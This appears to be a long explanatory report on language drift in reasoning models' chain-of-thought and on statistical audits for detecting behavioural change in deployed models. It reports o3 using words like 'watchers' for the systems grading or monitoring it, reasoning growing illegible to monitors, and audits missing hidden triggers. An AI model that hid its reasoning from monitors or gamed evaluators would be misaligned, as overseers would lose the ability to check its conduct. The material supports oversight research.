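METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar text when it tested GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. One sample contains the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed shortly by "Now final code steps". Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may use such words more or less often.

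### The definition and three theorems

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out to prove when training permits this kind of drift. They define the language drift of a model $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P^{(HL)}_{\mathcal X}}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of human language, which gives the probability that people would respond to a prompt $x$ with a particular piece of reasoning followed by a particular answer. The formula takes the KL divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities predict what people write, and averages it over human prompts. Nobody can calculate $P^{(HL)}$, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown. They also assume that every possible text has a nonzero probability, both in human language and in the models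 they compare.

They then prove three theorems about sequences of checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training:

1. RLVR permits unlimited drift. Across all sequences in which the expected reward never falls, $\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{(RL)})=\infty$.
2. SFT does not. Across all sequences in which the model never gets worse at predicting its training examples, there is a finite $\gamma$ such that $\sup \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n^{(SFT)})\le\gamma$.
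3. Any limit on drift also limits reward. For every limit $\epsilon$ there is a looser limit $\delta>\epsilon$ that permits a higher expected reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\mathcal R(\pi)>\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}\mathcal R(\pi).$$

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs a model that responds to each prompt with the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Mixing this model's behaviour into the starting model in ever larger proportions never lowers the expected reward, but makes the drift grow without limit.

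This shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that it is likely, because no training program has to follow that path. Sullivan and Koller agree and add that RLVR does not in itself cause drift. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would make large drift less likely.

The upper bound in Theorem 2 may also be too high to be useful, because its formula includes the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. That ratio could be extremely large for long texts. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

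### What Theorem 3 leaves open

The paper's strongest conclusion, that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance when they train models on new kinds of problem, is based on Theorem 3. In the proof, the highest-scoring model always gives the most likely correct answer, while people sometimes give other answers. Because the model assigns those other answers zero probability, its KL divergence from human language is infinite, so perfect accuracy counts as infinite drift.

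This can happen without any change to the reasoning. Suppose that people who write a given explanation of an urgent claim follow it with the right label 99% of the time. A model writes the same explanations as people, equally often, but gives the wrong label only once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 0.12 bits. If it errs once in a trillion attempts, its drift is about 0.32 bits, and the figure keeps rising as errors become rarer. A small amount of drift is enough for the model to earn nearly all the available reward.

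Sullivan and Koller grant that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. They give the example of a problem so hard that people usually write wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. If a model keeps writing the same wrong reasoning but gives the right answer, they say the interpretation of that reasoning has changed.

A model's reasoning text can be a poor explanation of its answer even if the words have kept their meanings, because the model might have found the answer through internal calculations that the text leaves out. Correct reasoning in plain English would also count as drift if people rarely write such reasoning for that problem, but a reader could still follow every word, as with a new mathematical proof.

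The measure also penalises a lack of variety. If the assistant wrote the same clear sentence for every heating claim, it would score very high, because it would almost never produce the many other explanations people use.

Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested Theorem 3 experimentally, and they don't know how much drift a useful gain in reward requires. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, as evidence that the theorem may matter in practice. Its developers found that a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance. The reduction was slight, according to a passage from the developers' paper quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's essay. Mixing languages also doesn't change what the words mean, and Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people do it too.

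### The experiment

Since nobody can calculate drift from human language directly, Sullivan and Koller measured legibility, which is how well an outside reader, human or model, can follow a text. They used three small base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The task was GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems with worked solutions. The procedure was as follows:

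1. Train each model by RLVR and, separately, by SFT on the worked solutions, with five random seeds for each method. This makes 30 runs.
2. Choose the checkpoint from each run with the best score on 128 withheld problems, and save its reasoning and answers.
3. Cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
4. Show each fragment, without the question, to three other small models that have had training as assistants, and ask them to guess the final answer.
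5. Record how often their guesses match the answer the trained model gave, whether or not it was correct.

A reader that can see where the reasoning is heading should guess better as the fragments get longer. Llama and Gemma were more accurate after SFT, and Qwen was more accurate after RLVR. Sullivan and Koller therefore repeated the comparison with checkpoints of similar accuracy.

They also measured self-legibility by using the other four runs of the same model and training method as readers. This tests whether separate runs develop a way of writing that they can all follow.

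| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Self-legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

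The first row may explain why Qwen differs. Before training, the models answered the question and then invented new ones, so the row combines cases where the first of several answers was correct with cases where the final answer was. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and Sullivan and Koller attribute about two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR to learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Their reasoning became less legible under RLVR than under SFT, while Qwen's hardly differed between the two. This fits the hypothesis that language drift is a side effect of learning to solve new kinds of problem.

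The support is modest because only one of the three models already knew how to do the task, and it was also the largest and most accurate. Gemma had the lowest accuracy before training, so the task was newest to it, yet its legibility gap was smaller than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for the reward to change it much, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

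The legibility gaps are hard to interpret because each figure is the area between two curves. If the horizontal axis ran from 0 to 0.9, an area of 0.56 would require an average gap of 62 percentage points. This is implausible, since Sullivan and Koller expect almost no gap for fragments shorter than half the text. The cuts are probably one unit apart on the axis. If so, the −0.24 for Llama is an average gap of less than 3 percentage points, presumably larger at the later cuts.

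Familiarity could explain part of the gap. SFT taught the models to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, and the three readers may have seen those solutions, or similar ones, in their own training. They could find that style easier to follow even if the RLVR text were equally clear. The same problem affects self-legibility. All the SFT runs learned from the same solutions, so it is unsurprising that the Llama and Gemma runs could read one another more easily. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, but the SFT runs could instead have been unusually alike.

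### Legibility and meaning

Legibility is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure what a word means. Suppose the assistant comes to use "urgent" for anyone who wants speed, and writes, "Customer wants a reply before travelling, so this is urgent." A reader will guess the label correctly every time, so the reasoning is perfectly legible even though "urgent" has drifted from the policy's definition. The opposite error happens when a small reader fails because the arithmetic is hard, although every word has its ordinary meaning.

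The paper's examples can also be read in more than one way. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 for a dog and offers a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by RLVR wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", which Sullivan and Koller treat as a shift in what the terms refer to. In another problem, the model calculated two fewer than 25 as "2 - 25 = 23". The minus sign may have come to mean "the difference between", or the model, which is small, may have written the numbers in the wrong order.

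An auditor can't settle this from a single text. They would have to run an application test on many similar problems, such as ones that give separate prices for an animal and a service, and see whether the model consistently confuses the two.

Sullivan and Koller checked that the models used their reasoning. When they swapped in reasoning of similar length from a different problem, the probability of the original answer fell for every model. This shows that the text as a whole affected the answer, but not which words did so or what they meant. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studied two proxies, how well models perform without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write in their reasoning, but neither measures the meaning of a word.

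### Do the odd words mean anything?

One view is that models develop a private but useful vocabulary. The best evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. They tracked the terms "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's training before any safety training. In five test scenarios, o3 rarely used the terms at first. Later checkpoints used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario's story, such as a system that might be grading or monitoring the model.

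That is semantic drift in the strict sense, because the shares of a word's uses changed between dated versions of the same system. Lexical drift also occurred. The words looked ordinary, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find them, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to spot. METR noted that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its evaluation to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation.

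Other research makes a private vocabulary more plausible. Sullivan and Koller report that word meanings shifted when Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play communication games. They also report that Zhu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use.

Still, "watchers" is close to its dictionary meaning when it refers to people who might be watching. The five scenarios tested whether the model would deceive or cheat, so oversight was a natural topic. The change may be more like new jargon than a new language.

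Jose (2025), in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, found that removing the illegible parts of the reasoning text considerably reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller infer from this that the text is useful to the model and therefore legible to it.

The objection is that Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately, which also removed any clear steps that came later. Suppose the claims assistant writes, "Boiler failed. Marinade marinade. Frost is due in nine hours, so this is urgent." Cutting before "marinade" also removes the frost warning, so the label may change even if "marinade" contributes nothing. The model may also do worse because it has never had to answer from half-finished reasoning.

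Jose scored the text in blocks of 5,000 characters and got similar results when he repeated the test with blocks of 500. This makes it less likely that the loss came from removing clear sentences inside the illegible blocks, but smaller blocks don't restore the clear text after the cut. A fairer test would delete only the odd words, keep everything else, and briefly train the model on the cleaned reasoning to make that reasoning familiar.

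A second view is that the words are leftover habits. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a successful attempt as a whole, so it also reinforces any useless words in it. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks from a winning match. A commenter under the essay quotes a Meta paper on a code-writing model that describes a similar process. Gibberish declined early in training because it usually lowered the reward, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

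The frequency of "marinade" fits this account. In tests of its alignment, o3 used the word 6,943 times as often as it appears in human text, and on science questions 8,344 times as often. 1a3orn uses these figures to argue that o3 was not trying to hide its thoughts, since if it were, it should have used the word more often in the alignment tests. The word is also unlikely to be a technical term from either subject, because it is about equally common in both. It could still be a connecting word like "therefore", which is common in every subject.

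A word can also have a function without having a meaning. 1a3orn suggests that a long run of filler may help a model escape a repetitive line of reasoning by pushing the earlier text further back. The passage in which o3 repeated itself and then returned to the question fits this idea. If 1a3orn is right, deleting the filler would reduce performance even though the words in it have no meaning. Jose's result therefore couldn't show that the words have meanings, even if the cuts had removed only those words.

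A third possibility is that the text is shorthand that the reader can't follow. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," written in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, which means "Only owners can merge." A programmer could probably work it out, but a claims handler might call it gibberish. The claims assistant might write "htg out, frost tn, U" for "The heating is out and there will be frost tonight, so the claim is urgent." The words have ordinary meanings, but the reader fails to understand them.

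Saving space is a good explanation for clipped sentences, jargon and mixed languages, but a poor one for o3's loops, because repeating "disclaim" ten times makes the text longer.

Each of the three accounts could be right about different words. "Watchers" fits a private vocabulary, while the repeated "disclaim" looks more like a habit or filler. 1a3orn adds that a word could start as an accident and become useful later in training. An auditor should therefore test each word separately.

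### Tests that could tell them apart

Suppose the word "lantern" starts to appear in the claims assistant's reasoning, and the auditor suspects that it means "danger after dark". Three tests could help the auditor check this.

| Test | Private vocabulary | Leftover habit | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the word appear? | In one kind of case | Wherever the habit occurs, whatever the case | Wherever its full form would fit |
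| What happens if a plain phrase replaces it? | The label stays the same if the phrase is right, but an unrelated word can change it | The label stays the same with either replacement | The label stays the same with the full form, but an unrelated word can change it |
| Does it help a reader predict the next step? | Yes, after studying the model's earlier reasoning | No, unless the habit tends to precede that step | Yes, for a reader who knows the jargon |

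To check whether "lantern" appears in stable contexts, the auditor reads 200 pieces of reasoning that contain it. If 85% of them concern dangers at night, compared with 20% of all claims, the word probably has a stable use. If the share is about 20%, the word has no visible connection with such dangers. The auditor should then check whether two people agree on the word's meaning in new cases, since it is easy to find a pattern in examples one has already read.

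1a3orn suggests a related check on the whole vocabulary. If the odd words form a working language, their frequencies should follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, in which a few words are very common and frequency falls regularly with rank. But random typing can produce a similar pattern, so a match would be weak evidence that the words mean anything.

In the replacement test, the auditor replaces "lantern" with "danger after dark" in one copy of the reasoning and with "saucer" in another, then has the assistant continue from that point. If the label changes in 3% of cases with the plain phrase and in 25% with "saucer", that is good evidence that "lantern" carries roughly the suspected meaning. If both figures are 3%, the word probably doesn't affect the label. If both are 25%, the auditor may have guessed the wrong meaning, or the assistant may be sensitive to any edit. Replacing ordinary words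 with close synonyms would show how much disruption an edit causes by itself.

This test requires that the auditor can edit the reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version, which is easiest with an open-weight model. If the insurer receives only a summary of the reasoning, it can't run the test, and the summary may no longer contain the odd words.

For the prediction test, a reader sees the reasoning up to and including "lantern" and guesses the next step, then repeats this on other cases with the word blanked out. If the reader is right 60% of the time with the word and 40% without it, the word contains useful information. Comparing readers can distinguish shorthand from private vocabulary. An experienced claims handler should understand shorthand at once, but would need to study the assistant's earlier reasoning to learn a private term.

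Correctly predicting what follows a word doesn't prove that the word has meaning. If the assistant habitually writes "disclaim" when a claim is difficult, a reader may learn that a change of approach usually follows, just as a listener may learn to expect speech after a cough. The replacement test can help distinguish habit from meaning, because removing a word written only out of habit should leave the next step unchanged.

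## Deciding whether a measured change is more than noise

An unchanged assistant still gets a drift score above zero because its answers vary from run to run and customers write different messages each month. Before drawing any conclusion from a September result, the auditor needs to know the noise floor, which is the drift score when nothing relevant has changed.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

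The auditor can estimate the noise floor from the March data alone:

1. Split the March uses of "urgent" at random into two groups.
2. Calculate the drift score between the groups with the same measure as for September.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 random splits and sort the scores.
4. Take the score that only 5% of the splits exceed.

In the running example, the share of uses about speed rose from 20% to 50%, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.073 bits. If the true share stays at 20%, two random samples of 20 uses each differ by more than about 0.08 bits one time in twenty, so 0.073 is within the noise. With samples of 100 uses each, that threshold drops to about 0.014 bits, and 0.073 is about five times as high.

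The random groups should therefore be as large as the samples in the real comparison. If the insurer wants to compare 100 March uses with 100 September uses, it should collect 200 in March and split them into two groups of 100. Splitting only 100 would give groups of 50, which would make the floor too high.

Auditors also have to measure noise under realistic conditions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared each of five open models with itself 1,000 times before comparing it with altered copies. They mixed their test prompts with random traffic because requests that a server processes together can slightly change one another's results. A noise floor measured on an idle test server could therefore be too low.

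A split of the March data leaves out ordinary differences between months, such as those caused by holidays and storms. The insurer can add comparisons of March with April and May if it has good reason to think the assistant didn't change. If the assistant was drifting slowly, those comparisons will raise the floor and hide later drift.

### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one:

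1. Calculate the drift score between the March and September uses.
2. Put all the uses in one pool and remove their dates.
3. Deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
4. Calculate the drift score between these groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of random scores at least as high as the real one.

Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, applied this test to individual words, with the cosine distance between average vectors as the score. They started with 1,000 shuffles, then increased the number to 10,000 if the p-value was below 0.05 and to 100,000 if it was below 0.005, because with only 1,000 shuffles one can't distinguish a p-value of 0.001 from a much smaller one.

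One of their words was "shovel", from a Reddit forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters. It appeared 5 times in 2011–2013 and 35 times in 2017, and the distance between the two periods was 0.104. The p-value was 0.0212 because 2.12% of the shuffled distances were at least that large.

The auditor can use a bootstrap interval to estimate the size of the change and its uncertainty. A computer draws a new March sample from the March uses, with replacement, so some uses appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for September, calculates the change, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

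With 20 uses a month, the interval for the rise from 20% to 50% would run from about 2 to 58 percentage points, so the auditor couldn't tell a trivial change from a very large one. With 100 uses a month, the interval would run from about 17 to 43 points.

The bootstrap works well for a difference in shares, which can be positive or negative, but it's a poor test of whether a distance is zero. A Jensen–Shannon divergence can't be negative, and nearly every resample gives a value above zero, so the bootstrap interval will usually exclude zero even when nothing has changed.

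### Testing fifty terms at once

For two shares, the auditor can also use a formula instead of shuffling:

$$z=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of uses, and $\bar p$ is the share in both months combined, which is 0.35 in the example. The further $z$ is from zero, the harder it is to explain the difference by chance.

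| | 20 uses per month | 100 uses per month |
|---|---|---|
| z for a rise from 20% to 50% | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.047 | about 0.00001 |
| Below 0.05? | Yes | Yes |
| Below 0.001? | No | Yes |

The formula is an approximation that can overstate the significance of a change when samples are small. An exact permutation test on the same 20 uses per month gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is above even the 0.05 threshold.

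The last row matters if the reference vocabulary has 50 terms. If none of them has drifted and the tests are independent, a threshold of 0.05 produces 2.5 false alarms on average and at least one in 92% of audits. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.001. Only the result from 100 uses is significant at that threshold. It would take about 55 uses a month for a rise of this size to reach it.

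Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses many real changes when the vocabulary is large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the terms that the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$P_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and reports the first $k$ terms. With 50 terms and $\alpha=0.05$, a p-value of 0.047 would qualify only if at least 46 other terms had p-values as small.

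Liu and colleagues used this procedure on their 97 Liverpool words, and it raised the p-value of "shovel" from 0.0212 to 0.0605. They also tested it on artificial data, where they changed the use of 500 words in a vocabulary of about 31,000. The correction reduced the number of false alarms among the ten highest-ranked words from about three to almost none, and at least 96% of the first 177 words were correct. However, it reported fewer than 190 words in any run, although some of the 500 changes affected only a single use and were impossible to detect.

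On the real forum, the correction left 30 of the 97 words with a significant change. Human raters had found no change in 40 of the words. The corrected test found no significant change in 35 of these, and the uncorrected test in 32. However, the correction lowered the correlation between the remaining words' distances and the human ratings from 0.561 to 0.478.

Liu and colleagues go too far when they attribute the change in "shovel" to random variation. An adjusted p-value of 0.06 is weak evidence of a change, but it isn't evidence that the meaning stayed the same. With only five early uses, the test could easily have missed a real shift.

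### Several uses from one conversation

These tests assume that each use of "urgent" is a separate piece of evidence. A customer who wants a quick reply may write "urgent" five times in one conversation, and the assistant may repeat the word each time. Those uses mostly reflect one customer and one claim.

If each conversation contains $m$ uses and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ uses are worth about

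$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 100 uses in each month come from 20 conversations with five uses each. If every use in a conversation has the same sense, $\rho$ is 1 and the 100 uses are worth only 20. The $z$ of 4.4 falls back to 2.0, which doesn't survive the correction for 50 terms. Even with $\rho=0.5$, it falls to about 2.6.

The auditor can avoid estimating $\rho$ by treating the conversation as the unit:

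- For a bootstrap interval, draw whole conversations with replacement and keep all the uses in each.
- For a permutation test, shuffle the dates between conversations, so that all the uses in one conversation move together.
- If the same customers write repeatedly, resample by customer instead.

Chauvin and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling at three levels: the models, the altered copies of each model, and the individual test results. Results from the same model resemble each other, so treating them as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

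Eleven runs of the scratched-table message, a fixed probe, show how the assistant treats that message, but they cover only one claim. To estimate how the assistant treats such claims in general, the auditor has to resample the probes rather than the runs.

### Rare words and unequal samples

A rare word tends to have a high drift score because the average of a few uses is unreliable. If nothing has changed, the expected squared distance between two average vectors is roughly

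$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much individual uses vary. For the 5 and 35 uses of "shovel", the bracket comes to 0.229. If the same 40 uses had been split evenly, it would have been 0.1. The uneven split therefore more than doubles the noise, even though the total number of uses is the same.

An auditor who ranks all the terms by raw distance will tend to put rare ones at the top. Average pairwise distance (APD) is less affected by rarity, provided the auditor doesn't compare a use with itself when calculating the distance within each month, but small samples still make it erratic.

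Unequal samples also distort a count of senses. If March has 50 uses and September has 500, September will probably contain more rare senses even if their true frequencies haven't changed. The auditor can match the samples as follows:

1. Find the month with fewer conversations that contain the term.
2. Draw the same number of conversations at random from the other month.
3. Calculate the drift score, repeat with 1,000 such draws and average the results.
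4. Calculate the noise floor with groups of this smaller size.

The months should also have a similar mix of claims. If a hailstorm raised the share of roof claims in September, the auditor can compare the months separately for each type of claim, such as roof and heating, then combine the results in fixed proportions.

Matching makes the scores comparable but doesn't add information about the rare word. Many researchers drop words below a minimum frequency. In Liu and colleagues' artificial data, the best minimum varied between 19 and 25 uses, and they could find it only because they knew which words had changed. A minimum also discards rare words with large, detectable shifts. The permutation test avoids this problem because its shuffled groups keep the original sizes, so it compares a noisy score with equally noisy ones.

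### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

An auditor who runs an ordinary test at the 0.05 level every week will probably raise a false alarm within a year. If the weekly tests are independent, the chance is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Dividing the threshold by 52 would solve this for one year, but the auditor would have to fix the number of checks in advance.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a z-test on a rolling window of scores after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another. When the data contained a change, 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second came before the change. A test based on betting had a false alarm rate of about 3% on the same kind of data, below its limit of 10%.

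### An audit test based on betting

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a betting test for comparing two versions of a model. The auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop at any time. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Send a new prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
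2. Give each output a behaviour score between 0 and 1. For the claims assistant, this could be 1 if the reply treats the claim as urgent and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Use a small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, to bet on how the two scores will differ.
4. Multiply the wealth by the return on the bet.
5. Stop and report a change if the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 when $\alpha=0.05$. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores and continue.

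The return on each bet and the new wealth are

$$S_t=\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}},\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}S_t.$$

Here $b_t$ is the baseline model's score, $b'_t$ is the current model's score, and $\phi_{t-1}$ is the network before it has seen either score. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is how much change the auditor will accept. It is 0 in the exact test, which is for detecting any change in the distribution of scores.

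If the model hasn't changed, the two scores have the same distribution, so the average return is 1 whatever the network has learned. The wealth can still rise by luck, but by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit covers the whole test, so frequent checks can't raise the risk of a false alarm above 1 in 20.

Suppose the network has learned that the September assistant is freer with "urgent". It gives −0.1 to an urgent reply and 0.1 to any other. When only the September reply is urgent, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. When only the March reply is urgent, it shrinks by a factor of 0.8, and when the replies agree it stays the same. In the earlier application test, 15% of claims became urgent and 3% stopped being urgent. At those rates, the average log growth per claim is

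$$0.15\ln1.2+0.03\ln0.8\approx0.021,$$

or roughly $\ln1.02$. With growth of exactly $\ln1.02$, the wealth reaches 20 after about $\ln20/\ln1.02$, or 152 prompts.

A tolerance of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 from the log growth at every prompt, so the test needs about 306 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.03, the wealth would shrink on average, and the test would probably never report this change. The actual number of prompts varies between tests, and a new network needs some data before it can bet well.

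### What the experiments found

Richter and colleagues first tried the exact test on toxic language. They gradually removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, saving ten versions of each. A separate program scored the toxicity of the outputs. They repeated the test 48 times for each version, with up to 2,000 prompts each time.

The test detected even the least-changed versions in nearly 80% of runs, and needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. False alarms were measured by comparing each original model with itself under different random seeds, and the rate stayed below 5% for all three models. With only 24 repeats, that means at most one false alarm per model, which would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 10%. The test's mathematical guarantee is therefore better evidence than this experiment that false alarms are rare.

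They then tested the tolerance on five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. At low tolerances, the test detected all five every time. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached each version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two of the tolerances. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, three or more would occur about 12% of the time, so chance is a plausible explanation, but the estimated distance may also have been wrong.

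The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model, but the number of prompts needed does, so a few hundred may not be enough for a current system. Richter and colleagues also point out that the test can miss isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts don't activate. It could also miss drift that affects only claims about insulin.

### Choosing a tolerance from the harm

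In Richter and colleagues' test, the tolerance is a limit on the "neural net distance", which is the largest average difference that any permitted network could find between the two models' scores. They used familiar kinds of variation as guides:

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 with two different sampling settings, scored for toxicity | 0.0038 |
| Llama 3 with and without examples in the prompt, scored for translation quality | 0.0072 |
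| Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less, scored for toxicity | 0.076 |

These guides show only what is normal, and a change no larger than the effect of a different prompt could still cause unacceptable harm, such as leaving families without heating. It's better to decide how much harm the insurer can accept, then convert this into a tolerance for measured change.

For a yes-or-no score and a network whose values can range from −0.1 to 0.1, the distance is 0.2 times the change in the share of urgent replies. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a change of five percentage points. If the range is −0.4 to 0.4, the same tolerance allows only 1.25 points, so the auditor has to report the network's range as well.

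Suppose the insurer handles 700 routine claims and 300 emergencies a month. If the share of routine claims that the assistant marks urgent rises by five points, repairers make 35 more unnecessary visits, which the insurer might accept. If the share of emergencies that it misses rises by five points, 15 more households go without urgent help. The insurer might accept a rise of no more than half a point in missed emergencies, which gives a tolerance of 0.001.

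The auditor should therefore test the two groups separately. This also prevents opposite errors from cancelling out in the total. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the auditor should stop each test at a wealth of 40 instead of 20.

A rare harm can take many prompts to detect, even with a strict tolerance. If the assistant misses one more emergency in every hundred, a test with a tolerance of 0.001 and the same small bets needs about 4,500 prompts. Larger bets would reduce that number, but they lose more when a claim changes in the opposite direction. For serious and rare failures, reading the cases may be more practical than waiting for a statistical test.

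### Monitoring without the old model

Richter and colleagues' test compares two models on the same prompts. If the provider has retired the old model, the insurer can use its stored answers from March, as long as it uses each prompt only once. It can't run the test on new live messages, because the old model never answered them.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a single stream of text. The method compares each new item with a fixed set of earlier ones, and 30 earlier items were enough to control false alarms in the paper's experiments. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about what might have changed, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. For the insurer, a useful question would be whether the customer mentions any danger.

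The method also worked on AI-drafted medical notes and clinicians' edits to them from 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the change much faster than those with a fixed measure. The proposed questions showed that clinicians had less need to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary text, which matched what rheumatologists reported.

The guarantee is weaker than Richter and colleagues'. Because the change could begin at any time, the method starts a new bet with every item and raises an alarm when the total wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. This ensures that the average wait for a false alarm is at least $1/\alpha$ items, though the bound is approximate when the comparison set is small. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average wait of only 20 messages. An insurer that wants no more than one false alarm per 10,000 messages on average needs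 a threshold of 10,000.

### Checking whether the judge has changed

If a language model judges the assistant's replies, a change in either the assistant or the judge could set off a drift alarm. Li tested a way to separate the two causes. The auditor keeps a fixed set of items with human scores and regularly has the judge rescore them. A change in the assistant can't affect these items, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human scores indicates that the judge has changed.

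In one experiment, Li gave the judge stricter scoring instructions. The judge scored one of 200 fixed items after every fifth new reply. After an alarm, the method waited up to 300 replies for the fixed items to show a change too. It correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other.

The method can give misleading results when there are too few fixed items. With 50 items scored a quarter as often, and a shorter wait of 50 replies, it attributed the change to the assistant in most runs where only the judge had changed. The insurer can use old replies that claims handlers have ruled on as its fixed items, but it needs to score them often enough to detect a changed judge before the main test raises an alarm.

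### Detecting silent changes in a provider's model

The insurer reaches its model through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. Recent methods can cheaply check whether the model behind an API has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) it gives to possible first tokens, which are words or parts of words. They compare the averages from two periods with a permutation test.

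A test based on log probabilities detected changes as small as one step of further training. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. However, only 23% of the reachable services returned log probabilities.

One study monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers contacted confirmed a change. To avoid false alarms, the study counted only scores at least 12 standard deviations above a service's recent average, so it may have missed smaller changes.

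A later method needs only the text of the answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where, with randomness at its minimum, two tokens are nearly tied to begin the answer. A model might answer such a prompt with "Yes" half the time and "The" the other half. A tiny change in its weights can break the tie, so that it always gives the same answer.

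Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found lasting changes in 8. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study, although the two studies used different services and thresholds.

An auditor should collect each set of test answers quickly, because a model can change partway through, as *You've Changed* (2025) points out. A sample that mixes old and new answers can hide the difference between them.

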